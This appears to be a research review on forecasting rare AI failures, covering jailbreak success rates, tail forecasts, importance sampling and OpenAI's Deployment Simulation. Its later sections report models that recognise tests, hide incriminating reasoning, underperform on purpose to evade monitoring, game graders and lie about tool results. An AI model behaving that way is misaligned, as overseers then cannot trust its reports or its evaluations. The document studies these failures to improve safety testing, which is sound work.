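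Extrapolating from 100 attempts to a million takes four tenfold steps. In the 92.6% case, SABER overestimated the unbroken fraction by a factor of 1.43 after one such step. If each further step added the same error, the forecast of the unbroken fraction would be too high by a factor of about 4 at a million attempts. The error could grow faster if the exponent keeps rising, as Biroli found, or change direction if a few targets are nearly unbreakable. Kazdan and colleagues warn that frontier developers need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond the range they tested.

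These methods also assume that attempts at the same target are independent and equally likely to succeed. Kazdan et al. and Biroli both exclude attackers who adapt to earlier answers.

Well-defended models are harder to forecast, even for a single tenfold increase in attempts. In Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1, two of the 14 scenarios had one success each in 200 attempts, and the other 12 had none. If all 14 scenarios have the same success rate, the forecast ASR@2000 is about 76%. If the rates follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and the same average, it is about 24%. The observed counts are less than three times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, which is very weak evidence for choosing between them. If the 12 unbroken scenarios are unbreakable, ASR@2000 is at most 14%.

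SABER's anchored formula fails on these counts. The two successes are spread so evenly that the best-fitting α is infinite, and the formula then predicts that all 14 scenarios will break. It relies on a power law that holds only when k is much larger than β, and here β is infinite too.

More attempts would help, especially if the red team chose their targets well. Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving each new attempt to the target with the fewest successes so far, and breaking ties in favor of the target with the fewest attempts. For Fable 5.1, that means concentrating on the 12 scenarios with no successes. Making 1,800 more attempts at each would measure ASR@2000 for those scenarios directly, but it would take 21,600 attempts, about eight times the size of the original test.

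## Can failures on untested prompts be forecast from the tested ones?

After release, a model faces prompts that the red team never tried, and repeating the old prompts doesn't test the new ones. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts once each and gets 1,000 refusals. The team can infer little about the next 100,000 prompts from the upper limits on the failure rate for a clean record. It can learn more from the same 1,000 prompts by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

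The elicitation probability of a prompt is the probability that a single response to it shows the bad behaviour. Because models usually choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, even a prompt that nearly always gets a refusal can occasionally produce the behaviour. Two prompts that both got refusals might have elicitation probabilities as different as one in a thousand and one in a trillion.

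One way to measure the elicitation probability is to sample many answers to the same prompt and find the fraction that are bad. If the bad behaviour is one specific answer, we can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens, given the tokens before it. This takes only a single pass through the model and works even when the answer is too rare to appear in the samples.

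Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

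### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among many new prompts from the highest ones in a small evaluation. They begin by converting each prompt's elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is −3.03 for one in a billion, −2.63 for one in a million and 0.37 for one in two.

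Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ. In an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, S is 0.1% at the highest score and 1% at the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Here a is a slope, not a count of successes, and it is negative because higher scores are rarer.

To extend the line, let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n reaches. At that score S equals 1/n, so

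−log n = a × Q(n) + b,

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Reversing the conversion gives an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast for the worst of n deployment prompts.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts the highest elicitation probability is one in a million, the tenth highest is one in a billion, and the eight between them lie on the same line. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 has changed the probability from 10^−9 to 10^−6, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

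| One prompt in | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 1.7% |

(Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with log n − b in place of log n + b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. In this example a is about −5.7 and b about −21.8, and the printed version would give 99.7% for one prompt in 100,000 instead of 0.2%. Their forecasts could hardly have been as accurate as they were with that formula, so it is probably a misprint.)

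The same line yields two other forecasts. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of M deployment prompts once.

If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the aggregate risk depends only on the average elicitation probability, p̄:

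1 − (1 − p̄)^M.

Averaging the 1,000 measured probabilities misses most of the risk in the example. The average is about 1.3 in a billion, which gives an aggregate risk of about 1 in 8,000 over 100,000 prompts. The fitted line gives 1.3%, a hundred times higher, because nearly all of the risk comes from prompts too rare to show up among 1,000. Averaging uses better data than frequency matching, so it doesn't give exactly zero after a clean evaluation, but it still leaves out every prompt worse than those in the sample.

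### What could bend the line

The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Suppose you repeatedly take the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. If these maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into a fixed pattern as n grows, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem allows only three patterns, known as Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is

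1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

which is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β) when x is large. Its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

The theorem doesn't determine which pattern applies to elicitation scores. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar line. This is a reason to try the method, but evidence that it works has to come from the accuracy of its forecasts.

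Even if the maxima follow the Gumbel pattern, the line can bend over the range that matters. Normally distributed scores have Gumbel maxima, but the logarithm of their tail probability curves steadily downwards. One normal draw in 100 is at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 is at least 3.09 above it. A straight line through these points gives 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true figure is 4.26. The forecast here is too high, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further.

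A mixture of different kinds of prompt can cause the opposite error. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time and is unrelated to anything in the other prompts. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 90,000 has an 83% chance of containing at least one. The ten highest scores in the evaluation then provide no information about the prompts most likely to cause failures in deployment.

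A line fitted to ten points is also noisy. If the top of the line in the example were at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would rise from 0.2% to 2.9%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each of the 19, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing a piece of harmful information, or a key word within that sentence. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024.

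They drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the evaluation scores. They call this the log-normal method because −log p is then log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

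| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the worst elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the method is usually decent but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell from a single evaluation which kind of forecast it has. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

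The direction of the errors matters for safety. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between red-team models, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further. A tail that curves gently downwards would produce this pattern.

The behaviour frequency was forecast only when the evaluation gave no reliable sign of prompts above the threshold, which ranged from 10% to 90%. The log-normal method's error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 as the evaluation grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts. More data should reduce random error, so the assumed log-normal shape is probably wrong. Typical prompts largely determine the fit, and they were a poor guide to the extreme ones.

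The aggregate-risk test used up to 500,000 deployment prompts, drawn with repetition from the 100,000 available. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to succeed.

Counting only a fixed sentence as failure is narrow, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Their forecasts for the worst of up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst evaluation prompt. When the highest elicitation probability passed 50% in deployment but not in evaluation, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the errors are small partly because the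 probabilities were already high, which leaves less room to miss by a factor of ten.

The method also worked reasonably well without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was under each one to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. For the worst system prompt, the method's forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

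In all of these tests, the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same source by design, so the results show how well the method works when the number of prompts changes, but not when the kind does. The extrapolations also covered at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would require six.

### Importance sampling

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every evaluation prompt, and sampling is an expensive way to get one. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion samples. Importance sampling can reduce this number greatly. The evaluator samples from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each bad answer:

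weight = (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

To estimate the original model's elicitation probability, the evaluator adds up the weights of the harmful answers and divides by the total number of samples. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half the time, and is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The evaluator would see about 250 harmful answers in 500 samples from the altered model, while 500 samples from the original would most likely contain none.

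Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem. They estimated how often randomly drawn prompts make a particular token the model's most likely next one, and the best method they found was importance sampling over prompts. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They weaken the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing, and tune the strength of the change on a tenth of the requests. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

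Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They train an altered version of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate another way, mainly the appearance of a given token somewhere in the output. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for tokens with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7, even when training is counted.

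The gain was much smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the largest gain was 35-fold, and when they could appear in any order, it was 11-fold. For the more common of these events, training took more compute than it saved. The three-token events were also more common than the single tokens, which explains part of the difference. But a harmful answer has far more possible forms than three tokens in any order, so the 800-fold gain is a poor guide to what a red team could expect.

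Estimation is harder when failures can take many forms, because the altered model has to cover them all. Suppose the original model can fail in two equally likely ways, and the altered model almost always fails in the first. Most estimates will then be about half the true value, but on rare occasions a failure of the second kind will appear with a very large weight and push the estimate far too high. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can't rule this out, since they may look stable while a whole class of failures is missing. Similarly, a red team that sees no successes can't rule out failures it hasn't sampled.

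In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri avoid the weights by blending the next-token scores of the small model Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusals have been disabled. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in the proportion of the blend. The method was as good as direct sampling at identifying which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples. This tests ranking, so it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but only in a basic form that used the unrestricted copy without the tuning that Angell and colleagues apply.

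### From one prompt to its neighbours

Estimating the elicitation probability of a single prompt takes little compute, so researchers can measure how much it varies between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability by several powers of ten. On Llama-3.1-8B, one request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had an elicitation probability of about 1 in 8 million, while its most effective rewording had a probability of 28%. A precise measurement for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone words the same request differently.

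Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the other 70%. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluation prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, their forecast for the chance that at least one of M new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^M.

The forecasts were close to the results. However, the prompts were split at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests in the tested set.

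This formula also uses frequency matching, but it counts prompts instead of attempts. For any τ above the highest evaluation value, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large M is. A developer whose worst tested prompt works 5% of the time would forecast that no prompt in a billion works 6% of the time. The formula suits levels of risk that many evaluation prompts have exceeded. For higher levels, a forecaster needs an assumption about the tail, such as the Gumbel line.

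### Sequential simulation and RARETRAP

Importance sampling usually requires access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which outside red teams rarely have. Sequential simulation can work with the model's answers alone, by breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a standard version in which the rare event is a score exceeding some high level. Its probability is the chance of passing a first, lower level, times the chance of passing a second level given the first, and so on up to the top. Three steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each step is common enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

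Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach in a system called RARETRAP. They study two failures that waste computing resources: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Both have a natural score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failing.

RARETRAP also needs a precise distribution over prompts. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary representation of a small second model, the surrogate. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, so the system can search near prompts that have already produced long answers.

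The run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort shows the steps:

1. RARETRAP sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. It made 900 variations on the prompts behind those answers, rejecting any whose answer fell below 878 tokens. The longest tenth now reached 1,719 tokens.
3. Another 900 variations raised the level to 8,118 tokens.
4. After 900 more, 33.5% of the answers in the final set reached 20,000 tokens.

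Using 3,700 prompts, the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. Sampling 3,700 prompts directly would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, using 1,900 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues advertise estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations", but that figure applies to failures with a probability of at least 10%, which their system measures by ordinary sampling. The rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases and found close agreement. They limit their accuracy claims to the range of probabilities in those four cases.

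The probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 produced overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate and to 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. The figures differ because they describe different collections of prompts, which need not resemble what people write. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are more useful for comparing models on a common set of prompts, or for checking whether a fix has made a failure rarer.

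It would be harder to apply the method to harmful answers. An answer can be halfway to 20,000 tokens, but a refusal usually has no equivalent measure of partial progress for the search to use. Yang and colleagues make this point about an agent that deletes important data. It is clear whether the agent did so, but there is no natural score for how close it came. The choice of score matters even for a harmless event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a related method that copies promising half-written answers and drops others, using the model's internal activity to measure progress. For one story prompt with a true probability of about 9 in 100,000, the average estimate ranged from 5 to over 12 in 100,000, depending on which layer supplied the measure and on other settings, and the spread between runs varied more than twentyfold.

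### What replaces frequency matching

Each of these methods gets beyond the observed frequency by assuming something that the sample alone can't establish.

| Method | What it estimates | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Risk over many new prompts | The line through the ten highest scores stays straight, and new prompts come from the same source |
| Distribution of tested prompts | Risk over new prompts, within the range already seen | New prompts come from the same source, and none worse than the worst tested one matters |
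| Importance sampling | Elicitation probability of one prompt | The altered model fails in all the important ways that the original can |
| Blending with a less safe model | Elicitation probability of one prompt | The trend across blends continues to the original model |
| Sequential simulation | Probability of a failure over a defined set of prompts | The score leads gradually to the failure, and the search reaches every important group of prompts |

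The methods can also work together. Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed sentence because sampling whole answers took too much compute, and Angell and colleagues suggest removing that limitation with importance sampling. A developer could use it to measure the elicitation probability of each evaluation prompt, then fit the Gumbel line to the results. The forecast would then cover harmful answers in general, but it would depend on both methods' assumptions. If the altered model missed some failures, the scores used to fit the line would be too low.

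Matching the observed frequency at every sample size commits a forecaster to strange beliefs about short and long series. The fitted Gumbel line avoids this because it describes a single distribution of prompts, which gives coherent forecasts for any M. But treating the line as exact repeats the mistake of treating an observed 1% as the known rate. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. Without them, a forecast of 0.2% for the worst of 100,000 prompts is best read as a rough order of magnitude, with a real chance of being wrong by a factor of a thousand.

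## Are evaluation attempts and deployment attempts exchangeable in practice?

Nearly every forecast so far has treated deployment as new attempts from the same source, on the same model, scored by the same judge. Few people who run evaluations believe that evaluation and deployment attempts form one exchangeable series. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

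The importance of each departure from exchangeability depends on how far it moves the forecast, and in which direction. If the success rate in deployment is f times the rate in the evaluation, and both are small, the expected number of successes is f times the forecast, and the chance of no successes is roughly the forecast chance raised to the power f. For example, a forecaster who is certain that the rate is one in a million gives a 37% chance of no successes in a million attempts. If the true rate is 1.5 times as high, the chance is 22%. If it is 21 times as high, the chance is less than 1 in a billion.

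### Prompts chosen because they are hard

Evaluators look for prompts that cause trouble. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations, for example, consist of real conversations in which earlier models gave bad answers. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared failure rates on these prompts with the rates in ChatGPT traffic after release. Some of the figures for GPT-5.4 are:

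| Kind of disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 answers in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 |

A forecaster who used the evaluation percentages as deployment forecasts would overestimate violent content by a factor of about 1,200. No single correction factor would fix the forecasts, because sexual content would be overestimated by a factor of only about 60. The ranking would also be wrong, since violent content was the more common failure in the evaluation but sexual content was eight times as common in deployment. The evaluation produced no extremism failures, so the forecast for extremism would be zero, which is too low.

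Selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new model each fail on 1% of prompts, but on different ones. A test set made up of the old model's failures will give the old model a terrible score and the new one a nearly perfect score, although users would see as many failures from one as from the other. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in a fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected those past models to do worse.

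Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that had success rates of 31% to 52% without any jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that complying with only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two fine.

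The same thing happened in OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers to challenging prompts about hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

### Rates that count different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates makes sense when both estimate comparable quantities and both measurements are valid. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. For instance, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for another attack. Their attack sampled 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other attack sampled only one. Someone who used the 89% to forecast the next single attempt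 would far overestimate its chance of success.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers to each request under each of the attack's settings. The success rate for a single answer (ASR@1) stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). But the chance that at least one of the 49 answers succeeded (ASR@49) started rising at temperatures well below those. Raising the temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and small chances add up over 49 answers. So a red team that tests at one temperature can get ASR@1 right for another temperature and still get ASR@49 badly wrong.

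Stopping rules cause a less obvious problem. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a post by a company that makes red-teaming tools, points out that many attack methods stop as soon as they succeed. Stopping early doesn't by itself break exchangeability. For a forecaster with a mixing distribution, 99 failures followed by a success support the same forecast whether the team planned to make 100 attempts or to stop at the first success.

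Stopping at the first success can bias the observed frequency. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, the frequency the team reports will average 4.7%, because early successes produce very high values. Pooling the attempts on many targets can cause the opposite error. If attacks succeed 50% of the time on half of the targets and 1% of the time on the rest, the average success rate is 25.5%. But the team will need about two attempts for each easy target and 100 for each hard one, so its pooled record will contain about two successes in every 102 attempts, or 2%. ASR@k avoids both errors as long as k is no larger than the number of attempts the team was willing to make, since it depends only on when each target first broke.

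### Judges that err differently

A judge's mistakes matter more when they differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and a judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly. On one system, the judge catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the other, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

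Even if the judge's error rates are the same in evaluation and deployment, its false alarms can greatly exaggerate the success rate in deployment, where few attacks succeed. They have little effect in an evaluation where many attacks succeed.

### Attackers who learn and attackers who improve

Red teams improve with practice, like de Finetti's marksman. A team with one success in its first 500 attempts and nine in its next 500 has the same 1% frequency as a team whose ten successes were spread evenly over 1,000 attempts. But if the attackers were learning, the 1.8% from the second half is a better guide to the next attempt, and may still be too low. The usual formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also fails, because it uses the same p for the hundredth attempt as for the first. OpenAI avoids the formula in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The attackers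 adjust their strategy as they go, and when they are allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n.

Attackers also get better between evaluation and deployment, because stronger models become available to them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They fine-tuned 22 models to remove their refusals so that the models would act as attackers. Each attacker used up to four automated methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

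They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to stand for general capability. The capability gap between an attacker with score s and a target with score t is

gap = ln[s/(1 − s)] − ln[t/(1 − t)].

If R is the fraction of requests that the attacker's best method broke, the median trend across targets was

ln[R/(1 − R)] = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For a target that scores 80%, this gives an attacker that scores 60% a success rate of about 8%. An attacker that also scores 80% gets 31%, and one that scores 90% gets 65%. The strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%, so the last two figures assume that only the gap between attacker and target scores matters. A red team that accurately measured the success rate of the weakest of these three attackers, and used it to predict that of the strongest, would have been too low by a factor of eight.

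The trend held fairly well on new models. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family of targets closely matched results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected for their capability, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Specialized training can also make an attacker stronger without making it more capable in general, as with Anthropic's two versions of Shade.

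A red-team rate increasingly understates the risk from a model that stays in service. Across a series of new models, the rate may fall because the red team isn't keeping up with the models' capabilities. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human red-teamers' success rates will fall for this reason once models surpass them. A low success rate for human attackers would then be weak evidence about attackers who use AI.

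### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues measured it by having GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and label each as a test or real traffic. In each group of traditional tests, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations it mislabeled, users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

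Recognising a test can make the forecast wrong only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included discussion of how someone might grade or monitor the model in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming, 76% from tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task) and 0.12% from real traffic. A monitoring model rated the influence of such reasoning on GPT-5.2's decisions from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 for the scheming tests, 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real traffic. They are one model's reading of another's reasoning, and they don't show whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse.

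Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it believes are real and 0.1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises every test, its misbehaviour rate in the evaluation will be 0.1%. If it also mistakes 5% of deployment cases for tests, its deployment rate will be 0.955%, more than nine times the forecast. Running more of the same tests would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise. The evaluation could also overestimate the deployment rate, for instance if a model treats an artificial scenario as a game in which misbehaviour does no harm.

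Humans or monitors can count these thoughts only if they can read the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. The problem may therefore become harder to measure as models improve.

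### Changes in users, tools and the model

Even an evaluation that copied today's traffic perfectly would become less accurate as the traffic changed. Suppose a model fails in 1% of coding tasks and 0.1% of ordinary chats. If coding grows from 10% to 40% of its traffic, its overall failure rate rises from 0.19% to 0.46%, although the model hasn't changed.

Williams and colleagues found that failure rates can vary a lot during one model's deployment. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not be the only cause. A published success rate describes one version of a system at one time. OpenAI warns in its later system cards that the scores it gives for older models come from updated versions and may differ from the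 scores at launch.

OpenAI runs many of its safety evaluations without the filters it uses in production, so it expects bad answers to reach users less often than they appear in the evaluations. Forecasting harm to users therefore requires estimating how much the filters catch, though an attacker who has found a way past them faces something closer to the bare model.

### A direct test: Deployment Simulation

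These departures can happen all at once and may partly cancel, so the best evidence comes from forecasts that someone later checked against deployment. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, ran such a test with a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, without identifying details.
2. Cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next answer.
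3. Have an AI grader count the answers that show each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the resulting rate as the forecast, and apply the same grader to real conversations after release.

The forecast is frequency matching with a small correction. If K of N answers are bad, the forecast is (K + 1/2)/(N + 1), which is the Beta rule with α = β = 1/2.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 11 categories of disallowed or harmful content and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of using a tool.

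The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. After improving the simulation, they revised the forecasts on April 20, which was after the release but before they first looked at the outcomes on April 21.

#### Direction and size of the changes

Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven. Deployment Simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Challenging Prompts, because three of its six misses were for extremism, where it found no failures in either the old or the new model and so predicted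 no direction. Over all 27 changes, large and small, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The forecast rates also followed the real ones closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. These results are less impressive than they look for a rare-event forecast, because much of the agreement comes from some kinds of misbehaviour always being far more common than others.

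For GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates predicted the real rates about as well as the simulation did. In the published figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as it was for GPT-5.2 gives a correlation of about 0.87, and both methods have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, but it didn't. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed count. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Before they corrected an error in one of the earlier rates, the simulation was slightly ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.20).

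The simulation did better than the "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which categories those will be, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the "no change" forecast is wrong by at least that factor. Still, a forecast that can detect change is valuable, and the simulation clearly did so in some cases. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 answers, and the simulation had predicted 198.

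The simulation also beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The blinded forecasts were clearly more accurate (p = 0.006), but the estimates contained an error. Fixing it after the outcomes were known weakened the result to p = 0.047, which Williams and colleagues don't treat as confirmation. The rival method was also limited because, for each category, it fitted a line to data from only three earlier models.

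#### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance variation in sampling can't explain this gap, because at the real rate 200,000 simulated answers would have contained about 70 cases, and the forecast corresponds to three or four.

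To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate answers to conversations from its own deployment and compared them with its real answers. The model and the users' messages were the same in both cases, so any large difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated answers to GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated answers to its own conversations, which isolates the effect of changing the conversations.

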